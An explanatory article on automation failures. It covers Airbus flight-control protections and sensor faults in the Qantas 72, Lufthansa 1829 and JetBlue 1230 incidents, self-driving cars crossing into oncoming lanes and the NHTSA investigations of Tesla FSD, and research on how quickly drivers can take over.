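| Normal | Normal operation, including after some faults | Limits on angle of attack, load, pitch, bank and high speed |
| Alternate | After certain faults or combinations of faults | No high angle-of-attack protection; some other protections work differently |
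| Direct | After further failures | None; the surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's controls |

The simpler control laws give the pilot more authority but less protection. A crew can also force the computers into these laws by switching off the right equipment. Pilots can therefore override even a hard limit, but knowing which switch to use is difficult.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The A330 had three identical units that supplied measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. One of them began sending short bursts of false values, or spikes, and marked the false air data as valid. Many of the spikes occurred when the unit's processor put the label of one measurement on the value of another, so an altitude could arrive labelled as an angle.

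The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The crew heard warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast, although it was doing neither. The captain's speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, so he flew using the first officer's display and the standby instruments. The nose dropped two minutes after the first spike.

The false data got past the filter because of its timing. For most measurements the A330's computers used the median of the three units' values, but for angle of attack they used the average of sensors 1 and 2. Airbus made this exception because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, while sensor 1 was on the left. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two on the right could give similar wrong readings, which would make the median wrong even if sensor 1 was correct.

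Airbus therefore added other checks against a single bad sensor. ATSB investigators and Airbus reconstructed how the spikes passed through them:

1. A spike from sensor 1 differed too much from the median. The computers stopped using the current readings and kept the last good value, about 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in less than a second. If it had lasted longer, the computers would have rejected air data from that unit for the rest of the flight.
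3. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. For one sample, the computers accepted the average of sensors 1 and 2 without the usual limit on sudden changes and without comparing all three sensors again.
4. That average was (50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2, or about 26 degrees. In cruise, the true angle is typically 2 or 3.
5. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall. One moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and the other added 6.

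The captain pulled back at once. For about 1.8 seconds his stick did not affect the aircraft's pitch, because both protections remained active. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

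Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again. During the first pitch-down, the master computer's checking channel had detected a difference between the elevator's position and its own calculation, because the two channels sampled the false data at slightly different moments. Another computer took over, but it used the same algorithm, and when it received the same kind of spikes it commanded the second pitch-down. This one was milder, partly because the system changed to alternate law during it and lost one of the two functions pushing the nose down. The captain's stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

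A soft limit might have let the captain lose less height, but it would probably not have prevented most of the injuries. Even a pilot who reacts immediately needs a moment to counter an abrupt movement, and by then people without seat belts had already left their seats.

The crew could have prevented the second pitch-down by pressing a button on the overhead panel that switches off the faulty unit's air data, but the fault light for the air data half of the unit never came on. The light for the other half did, and the crew followed the instructions on their screen, which did not tell them to switch off the air data. They called the airline's maintenance centre by satellite phone. Staff there noticed that the fault messages had the first unit in common, but the only switch they suggested was for one of the flight control computers, and using it changed nothing. The crew landed at Learmonth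 in Western Australia 50 minutes after the first pitch-down, with false warnings still sounding.

Airbus then gave crews a procedure for the fault. Another Qantas A330 had the same fault on 27 December 2008, and its pilots switched off the air data 28 seconds after the spikes began. The aircraft did not pitch down. This is weak evidence that the procedure worked, because the unit from flight 72 had produced similar faults in 2006, when the crew left it on for half an hour and the aircraft did not pitch down either. Changing the software was a more secure fix than the procedure. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the manufacturer of the faulty unit modified the unit to detect such errors better.

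The original design had passed peer review, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. Although the flaw had injured more than a third of the people on board, the ATSB concluded that it fell within the certification limits, because its effect was rated "hazardous", one grade below catastrophic, and this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. The protections could not cause the same kind of dive close to the ground. In Airbus's simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

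The trigger for the spikes is still unknown. ATSB investigators considered a software bug, damaged software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. They also considered whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip, which can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, but they had too little evidence to decide. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian solar research centre, states that the Australian investigators considered such a strike extremely unlikely, but the ATSB's report leaves the question open.

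The investigators treated particle strikes as a continuing risk to aircraft electronics. The ATSB's *AO-2008-070-SI-07* (2011) noted that certification rules did not specifically require aircraft to be designed against them. European regulators had, however, begun to ask about the risk when certifying new aircraft such as the A380.

### Lufthansa 1829

The spikes on Qantas 72 were far from the true values, but the false readings on Lufthansa flight 1829 were normal for an aircraft in flight, and two sensors gave matching readings.

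The A321 left Bilbao in Spain on the morning of 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. About eight minutes after take-off, while it climbed through cold air, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze, one stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 4.6, according to the flight recorder. These readings caused no trouble at first, but the angle that triggers stall protection falls as the aircraft accelerates, and it was still gaining speed.

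The co-pilot noticed that the protected range on his speed display was growing unusually fast. He reduced the climb to let the aircraft accelerate, a sensible response to a real loss of margin, but in this case more speed lowered the threshold further. When he disconnected the autopilot, the threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees and the computers had calculated an angle of 4.5 degrees, so the protection activated immediately and lowered the nose.

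Over the next 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where it had started.

The third sensor was correct, but it did not help. As long as the computers accepted data from the first two, they used only those two in their calculations and kept the third for comparison. About a minute after the descent began, they rejected the third because it disagreed with the others. This rejection did not cause the dive, but it removed the only correct source of data while the crew were trying to recover.

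The commander now had to hold the stick more than halfway back to fly level. The autopilot would not engage, and the trim could not raise the nose any further. The crew found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. They restarted two of the flight computers, without success, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians.

The technicians first suggested switching off the third sensor's air data unit if necessary, although that sensor was the one reading correctly. The crew did this at 8:36, saw no change and switched the unit back on. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that the first two sensors might have frozen, and five minutes later that turning off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew turned it off at 8:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they no longer had enough data for normal law and changed to alternate law, which removed the stall protection. The commander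 could stop pulling, and the autopilot worked again.

This override worked at once, but the crew needed almost an hour and outside help to find it. They had that time because a strong pull could still hold the aircraft level. Airbus later warned that, with two or three sensors stuck, even a full pull might not stop the nose from dropping. A crew would then have had to identify the switch during the descent. A soft limit, which the co-pilot could have overridden with extra force, would probably have helped, since the false command was continuous and he opposed it from the start. This makes Lufthansa 1829 a better argument for soft limits than Qantas 72.

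In December 2014, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if the fault occurred. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day. Both also issued similar instructions for the A330 and A340. When Airbus designed those aircraft, it had considered that two matching errors could defeat the comparison of sensors, but it judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable".

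But sensors on the same aircraft share the same weather and maintenance, so one cause can make several fail at once. The BFU reported that an examination found no contamination or damage that would explain the Lufthansa blockage. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an earlier blockage near Perpignan, France, occurred because water had entered two sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft. The water froze at altitude three days later.

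### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 software recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

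The autopilot stayed engaged throughout. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, based on early information from the American authorities, reports that the uncontrolled movement lasted about four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the surfaces that control pitch and roll, to another. JetBlue's technicians identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to a maintenance report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

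On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that it had found a weakness in one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, exposure to solar flares could make the elevators move violently enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

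Airbus estimated that the problem affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Planes grounded as extreme solar radiation hits essential flight controls*. Most needed only a software change that took around two hours, and a smaller group needed new hardware. The FAA's order covered about 545 aircraft, and FLYING Magazine's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that most US airlines avoided serious disruption.

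Airbus said publicly that "intense solar radiation" might have caused the malfunction, but space-weather specialists doubted this. The particles most likely to upset a computer arrive in bursts of protons, which some intense flares produce, and SIDC points out that none was in progress in late October. Most of the experts SIDC describes thought a cosmic ray was more likely. Cosmic rays come from beyond the solar system and reach aircraft even when the Sun is quiet. Clive Dyer, a space radiation specialist quoted in *Struck by a cosmic ray*, also ruled out solar activity.

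The objection about the particle's source does not make the recall unnecessary. Less than two weeks after the JetBlue flight, a powerful flare raised radiation at flight altitudes for several days. A computer that a single cosmic ray could upset would have been at greater risk then. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), researchers at the Surrey Space Centre called the JetBlue incident "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72. The resemblance is suggestive, but it does not settle the cause, because nobody established that a particle had struck the Qantas unit.

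The NTSB's preliminary account does not mention radiation. It reports that Airbus's assessment of the flight controls identified ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor. A particle strike is compatible with this finding, since a particle may corrupt a value in memory and the software determines whether that value can move the elevator. The remedy also suggests that the software was involved, because airlines replaced L104 with a version called L103+ and most aircraft needed no new hardware. A particle could still hit the same chip, so the change must have been meant to stop the error from reaching the controls.

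The NTSB's investigation was still open in August 2026, so none of this is a final finding. The agency had sent the ELACs to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their allegation that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault involving these computers. No court has yet tested that claim.

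After the Lufthansa incident, EASA gave pilots a procedure. In 2025 it required airlines to remove the suspect software before carrying passengers again. A procedure would have been little use on JetBlue 1230, because the movement lasted about five seconds and the autopilot corrected it before a crew could have found the right switch.

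## Why self-driving cars enter the oncoming lane

A self-driving car has no sensor that measures where its lane is, whereas an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor measures the quantity that the flight computers need. The car's software has to infer the lane many times a second from paint, kerbs, other traffic and sometimes a stored map. On a two-lane road, an error of a metre or two can put the car in front of oncoming traffic.

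### From camera image to steering wheel

Cameras supply most lane information, because paint differs from asphalt mainly in colour and brightness. Some companies add radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses all three. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 driver assistance system despite its name. It relies on cameras alone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021.

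The software picks out the parts of each image that look like lane lines, kerbs or the edge of the asphalt, and fits curves through them to estimate where the lane runs. Where the paint has worn away, it has to assume how the curve continues. If it detects only the two road edges and treats the whole surface as one lane, it steers for the middle of the road, where the centre line should be, and half the car is in the oncoming lane.

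Roadworks can leave two sets of visible lines. Workers grind off the old paint and lay temporary markings, but the ground-down surface can still shine in low sun or rain, sometimes more brightly than the new paint. On American roads, a yellow line separates opposing traffic and a white line separates lanes going the same way, so software that classifies a yellow line as white may treat the oncoming lane as a second lane open to the car. Glare can hide the lines completely. Fog hides distant markings first, so the software may detect the nearest few metres of line but miss the bend ahead.

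Some systems also compare the sensor data with a detailed map of the lanes and their directions. This helps where paint is missing, but it can do harm if the road has changed since the survey, for example if a city has made a one-way street two-way. Even with an accurate map, the system can misjudge the car's position. An error of 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, is enough to place the car in the adjacent lane on the map.

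Junctions are harder because they often have no lane markings across them. Where traffic drives on the right, a car turning left onto a divided road has to cross the nearer carriageway and join the farther one. If the software picks the nearer carriageway instead, the car turns too early and heads into oncoming traffic.

The system must also predict what other road users will do. If it mistakes a queue at a red light for a line of parked cars, it may pull out to pass them and have no gap to return to. A different prediction error led two Waymo cars to hit the same pickup within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo recalled its software because the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

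A planner then compares possible paths, often by giving each one a penalty for risk, discomfort, delay and broken traffic rules. Suppose crossing the centre line adds 20 points and each second of waiting adds 1. After more than 20 seconds behind an obstacle, driving round it has the lower penalty. This is reasonable behind a broken-down lorry if the other lane is clear, but dangerous if the obstacle is a queue or if the cameras cannot detect an approaching car.

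The steering also has limits. A car going round a bend needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. At 20 metres a second on a 100-metre bend, that is 400 ÷ 100 = 4 metres per second squared. If the designers have limited the system to 3, the car will run wide. In a country that drives on the right, this will take it across the centre line on a right-hand bend, even if every earlier stage was correct.

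### Separate modules or one network

Engineers can build these stages as separate modules and inspect the output of each. When a car crosses the line, they can check whether the lane estimate, the prediction or the plan was wrong. But each module passes on only what its designers chose to include. A lane module might output its most likely curve and discard a second that was almost as likely, and the planner would then treat an uncertain lane estimate as certain.

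The alternative is to train one network to turn images directly into driving commands, mostly by imitating recordings of human drivers. According to Tesla's release notes, FSD version 12, which reached customers in 2024, used a single network of this kind on city streets in place of more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. A network trained this way can pick up cues that nobody thought to program, such as the path other cars take through an unmarked junction.

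A neural network trained on human driving may have no explicit rule against crossing a double yellow line. It may have only a tendency to stay to the right of it, learned from drivers who sometimes cross the line to pass a delivery van. The network has to learn from examples when crossing is acceptable, and few of those examples come from unusual junctions. After a mistake, engineers may not find a single wrong number to correct. They have to add examples, retrain the network and check that its driving has not become worse in other situations.

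The designs can overlap, since a network trained as a whole can still produce a separate lane estimate for engineers to inspect. Engineers can also follow the network with a conventional check that rejects any path into an opposing lane. That check needs the correct lane direction, so it can also fail if the map is wrong or the software misreads a lane line.

### Slow drift and wrong manoeuvres

A self-driving car can drift gradually across the centre line, or it can cross because its software planned a path across it. The steering keeps correcting towards the estimated middle of the lane, so a drift that lasts for seconds usually means the estimate is moving. This can happen when the software follows an old lane marking that slowly diverges from the new one.

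Suppose the two lines diverge by one degree and the car is travelling at 25 metres a second, or 90 km/h. It moves sideways at

25 × sin 1° ≈ 0.44 metres a second.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, and it reaches the line in just under two seconds. If the lines diverge by a quarter of a degree, the car takes more than seven seconds.

In a wrong manoeuvre, the car follows its plan accurately but the plan is bad. It may turn into the wrong carriageway or move smoothly into the oncoming lane with its indicator on. A video from the first day of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, in June 2025, shows a car begin a left turn, abandon it and drive a short distance on the wrong side of a double yellow line. A Tesla employee was in the passenger seat.

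Drift and wrong manoeuvres need different remedies. Better lane estimates would reduce drift, and a monitor could catch some of it by comparing the camera's lane with the map or with the paths of other cars. A monitor that compares the car's position only with its planned path would miss a wrong manoeuvre. Catching one requires an independent check of the direction of traffic in the target lane. A human supervisor also has less warning of a wrong manoeuvre, because a wrong turn can look just like a correct one at the start.

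### Why the system can be confident and wrong

Recognition software usually gives each output a confidence score. The score shows how strongly the network favours that answer over the other available answers, which is different from the chance that the answer is right. A common final step, softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. If the raw scores are 6 for "own lane", 2 for "oncoming lane" and 1 for "no lane", softmax gives "own lane" a confidence score of about 98%.

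e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 98 per cent.

The percentages always add up to 100, so the network cannot output "unclear" unless its designers provide that option. An image unlike anything in the training data can still produce a score of 98 per cent. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern image classifiers were often less accurate than their confidence scores implied.

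Checking several images in a row is of limited help because glare lasts for many images and an old line stays on the road, so the same error can recur. If errors were independent and each image had a 10 per cent chance of one, three consecutive errors would occur once in a thousand times. Repeated errors from glare or an old line are common-cause failures, like the two frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829.

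Combining sources can even increase confidence in a wrong answer. A standard method weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its stated uncertainty. Suppose a correct map puts the middle of the lane at 0, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres. The camera, following an old line, puts it 1.2 metres to the left with an uncertainty of 0.2. The weights are 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4 and 1 ÷ 0.2² = 25, so the combined estimate is

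(4 × 0 + 25 × 1.2) ÷ 29 ≈ 1.03 metres to the left.

The combined estimate is now more than a metre off, yet its stated uncertainty is 1 ÷ √29, or about 0.19 metres, which is smaller than that of either source. A careful design would treat the large disagreement between map and camera as a sign that one of them had failed.

Researchers have also caused lane errors deliberately. Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported in 2019 that three small stickers on the road could lead a Tesla using Autopilot, an older assistance system, into the oncoming lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that patches resembling dirt on the road made a commercially available lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane in more than 97 per cent of tests based on recorded drives, taking less than a second on average.

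### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla traffic violations

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas equipped with FSD. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and nobody killed.

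Those totals combine red-light violations, wrong-way driving and misuse of turning lanes. NHTSA also broke the reports down by type, although a report can fall under more than one.

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
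| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Company reports account for 11 of the 14 crashes, and only two of those allegedly involved driving into an opposing lane. The other three crashes came from complaints, so even if all three involved wrong-way driving, the total would be five.

The wrong-way reports describe cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. Most of these sound like driving errors. NHTSA wrote that in some incidents FSD appeared to change lanes into oncoming traffic with little notice to the driver or opportunity to intervene. The agency is therefore investigating the warnings and the time drivers have to respond, as well as the driving errors.

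At least one of the red-light problems may have been repeatable, since several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. The repeated incidents suggest that something about the intersection causes the system to fail, although the document does not identify it.

By 3 December 2025 the number of reports had risen to 80: 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports. That day NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state what the system had detected, whether this conflicted with the map, which lane the car was aiming for, which warnings it gave and what the driver did. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. With those answers, investigators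 could tell whether the car had misread a line, used a wrong map or planned badly.

The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but Tesla asked for more time. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day. It expected to complete detailed answers for only about ten incidents a week, and called three large requests in short succession "unduly burdensome". Electrek (2026) reported that a second extension moved the deadline for crash data to 9 March. NHTSA (2026) then gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its software changes.

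On 20 March NHTSA extended the deadline for the last of the answers about individual crashes to 17 April. The case was still a preliminary evaluation, and the agency had not decided whether FSD had a defect.

Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the investigation opened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). According to NHTSA, Tesla's general position is that FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times. This makes the driver responsible for catching a wrong turn, whether or not the driver has a realistic chance to do so.

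### The investigation of degraded vision

On 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into what happens when the cameras do not have a clear view. On 18 March 2026 the agency raised it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

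FSD has software that should detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that the software fails to do so. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These crashes are at most indirect evidence about cars entering the oncoming lane. FSD uses the same cameras to find lane lines, and a driver who gets no warning of bad visibility has no particular reason to check the car's position in its lane.

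Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected only three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Sriram and Shepardson reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters about the upgraded investigation. More of its technical case may be in its confidential answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, so there is no public version.

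In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla more questions, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers find a quieter alert less annoying, but they are also more likely to miss it. The agency also requested material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras.

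Other questions concern the confidence threshold for an alert and the numbers of correct and false detections. If designers set the threshold so low that the system reacts to every patch of haze, drivers get constant warnings and perhaps unnecessary braking. If they set it higher, the system misses more real cases. NHTSA asked whether changes to reduce false braking had affected the number of missed detections.

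The agency also asked Tesla whether its advertising matched what the system could do. The agency's examples included a company post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by chief executive Elon Musk saying it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such claims are less likely to take over in fog before the system warns them. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

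### Driverless cars on the wrong side

More sensors do not prevent every wrong-way error. On 19 June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix stopped a driverless Waymo car that had been driving in an oncoming lane. The car pulled into a car park, and the officer spoke to a Waymo employee through the car's communication system. Waymo said the car had encountered inconsistent construction signs.

That explanation fits temporary layouts, where a car may detect every cone and sign correctly but still map them to the wrong lane. However, it comes from the company, and the police video shows only the car's behaviour, not its software's output. Nobody was driving, so the officer had to stop the car from outside.

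NHTSA had begun investigating Waymo's system the month before, including incidents with cars in opposing lanes. The agency closed the case in July 2025. By then Waymo had recalled its software because cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers, a different fault from the one in Phoenix.

In December 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software on 332 vehicles because it could take them across the yellow centre line near intersections or leave them stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox began investigating after one vehicle made a wide right turn in August and stopped partly in the opposing lane. It had found 62 cases by early December and reported no collisions from them.

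Zoox said that such manoeuvres were common among human drivers but did not meet its standards. The recall therefore concerned how the software planned its path near junctions, and detecting the lane markings more clearly would not necessarily have fixed the problem. Because Zoox runs its own fleet, it could search its driving records for line crossings that harmed nobody, whereas NHTSA's count for Tesla depends heavily on drivers who file complaints.

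### What the complaint counts leave out

The original Tesla investigation counted 58 incidents among 2.88 million vehicles, or about one report per 50,000 vehicles. This ratio doesn't measure how often FSD drives into oncoming traffic, because some owners use the system every day and others hardly ever. Calculating that rate requires the number of miles driven with FSD on, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide by month.

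The number of incidents is also uncertain. A driver who corrects a wrong turn in time may never report it, while news of an investigation may prompt others to report old incidents. The rise from 58 reports to 80 in two months therefore does not show that the software got worse. Some people who complained may also be wrong about whether FSD was on.

Company reports have gaps too. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting. The agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. In the visibility investigation, Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting.

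The lack of good figures also makes favourable claims hard to check. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete. The letter is political, but its complaint about gaps in federal data is consistent with NHTSA's own concerns about late reports. A fair comparison with human drivers would have to match roads and conditions as well as miles.

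Knowing that a driver-assistance system was on before a crash may not be enough to establish the cause. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed a grassy median, hit a tree and collided head-on with a Chevrolet, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash*, which relays Electrek's reporting. The driver may have taken over before the car left the road. A record of the steering commands and the driver's inputs could show who or what was steering, but Tesla withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential.

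## How much time a person has to take over

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.8 metres a second, it reaches the centre line in one second. An oncoming car of the same width, centred in its own lane, is another 0.8 metres beyond the line, so the drifting car enters its path after

(0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = 2 seconds.

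This is a fast drift, about 1.8 degrees off course at 90 km/h. The car also keeps moving sideways for a moment after the driver starts to steer back. With a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the drift takes 0.8 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.27 seconds to stop, and the car moves another 0.11 metres in that time. The driver therefore has to start steering within about 0.9 seconds to stay in the lane, and within about 1.9 seconds to stay out of the oncoming car's path.

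### From noticing to steering

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet into position, and acting. If the car is approaching the lane line, for example, the driver has to see this, realise that the system will not correct it, take hold of the wheel and steer back. Someone driving an ordinary car does not have to work out whether the car will correct itself.

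*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) reviews reaction times for use in court cases. The researchers expect a driver who is already steering by hand to respond to an urgent, unexpected event in 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. In an experiment they cite, drivers with their hands off the wheel needed about 0.3 seconds more to grab it. Someone holding a phone has to put it down first, and moving the arms can take longer than perceiving and understanding the signal.

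Measurements of takeover time usually leave out the last stage, steering well. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report that researchers commonly stop timing when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. A driver who jerked the wheel and left the road would therefore still record a short takeover time.

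### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. In these studies, a car drives itself until it meets an obstacle or reaches a limit such as missing lane markings, and the participant takes over by braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest times came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

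When there was an immediate risk of collision, the mean response time fell to 2.25 seconds, which is still too slow for the drift example. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives a better idea of what causes delays.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
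| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Any warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning sound, compared with a visual warning alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers received a warning in 486 of the 520 conditions, so the overall mean mostly describes people who have just been told to take over. The published standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the studies' averages vary, not how much individual drivers differ. An experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, gives a better idea of individual differences. In light traffic, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to respond to a warning sound,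 with a standard deviation of 0.97. In heavy traffic they took 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17.

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed for the average driver gives many people too little time. Some drivers never respond, and the averages don't include them.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues, which Paula and colleagues summarise, is closer to the drift example. A sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane on a straight road. Drivers using a Level 2 system took 1.27 seconds on average to steer (standard deviation 0.61), while drivers steering by hand took 0.69 seconds (standard deviation 0.30).

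These figures allow a rough estimate for the drift example. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail, about 73 per cent of the assisted drivers would start steering too late to stay in the lane, compared with 22 per cent of those steering by hand. About 14 per cent of the assisted drivers would be too late to avoid the oncoming car's path, compared with about 0.5 per cent of those steering by hand. The exact percentages depend on the assumed curve, but an extra half-second on average can make the worst outcome many times more likely.

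### What simulators miss

Participants can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may hurry less than they would on a road. On the other hand, they know they are in an experiment, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. People take over about one second faster the second time, so this repetition makes the average times shorter than they would be for an owner whose car has never failed before. Few studies recorded how drowsy the drivers were.

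Takeovers in real cars were faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Manufacturers usually use trained test drivers who expect failures. If most of these takeovers involved such drivers, ordinary owners would probably be slower. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how quickly a commuter would respond after months of uneventful driving.

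### When the system gives no warning

If a system detects that it is reaching its limits, it can request a takeover in advance. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite suggest that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten is probably adequate. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. But a system that follows the wrong line with high confidence will not issue a request. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for a failure with no explicit alert, which the driver has to detect unaided.

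Paula and colleagues based a simulator experiment on a failure they had seen on real roads. They drove a Volkswagen with Travel Assist and a Tesla with Autopilot along a winding country road, and found that the cars could cross into the oncoming lane on tight bends because the systems had a limit on how hard they could turn. The cars had already crossed the centre line when they displayed the message to take over steering immediately.

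The researchers reproduced this behaviour in a simulator built from a shortened Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform. None of the 32 participants managed to keep the car in its lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, including the time to get their hands back on the wheel. The law in such cases still assumes that the driver can control the car at all times, and crash experts apply reaction times measured in manual driving. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the use of those reaction times, although 32 people are too few to set a new standard.

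In a second test, the car braked for no reason. Participants could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so. Half of all participants had received the information a car manual gives about the system. Drivers instinctively brake or steer in an emergency, so an override that requires them to accelerate is hard to use even when they have read about it.

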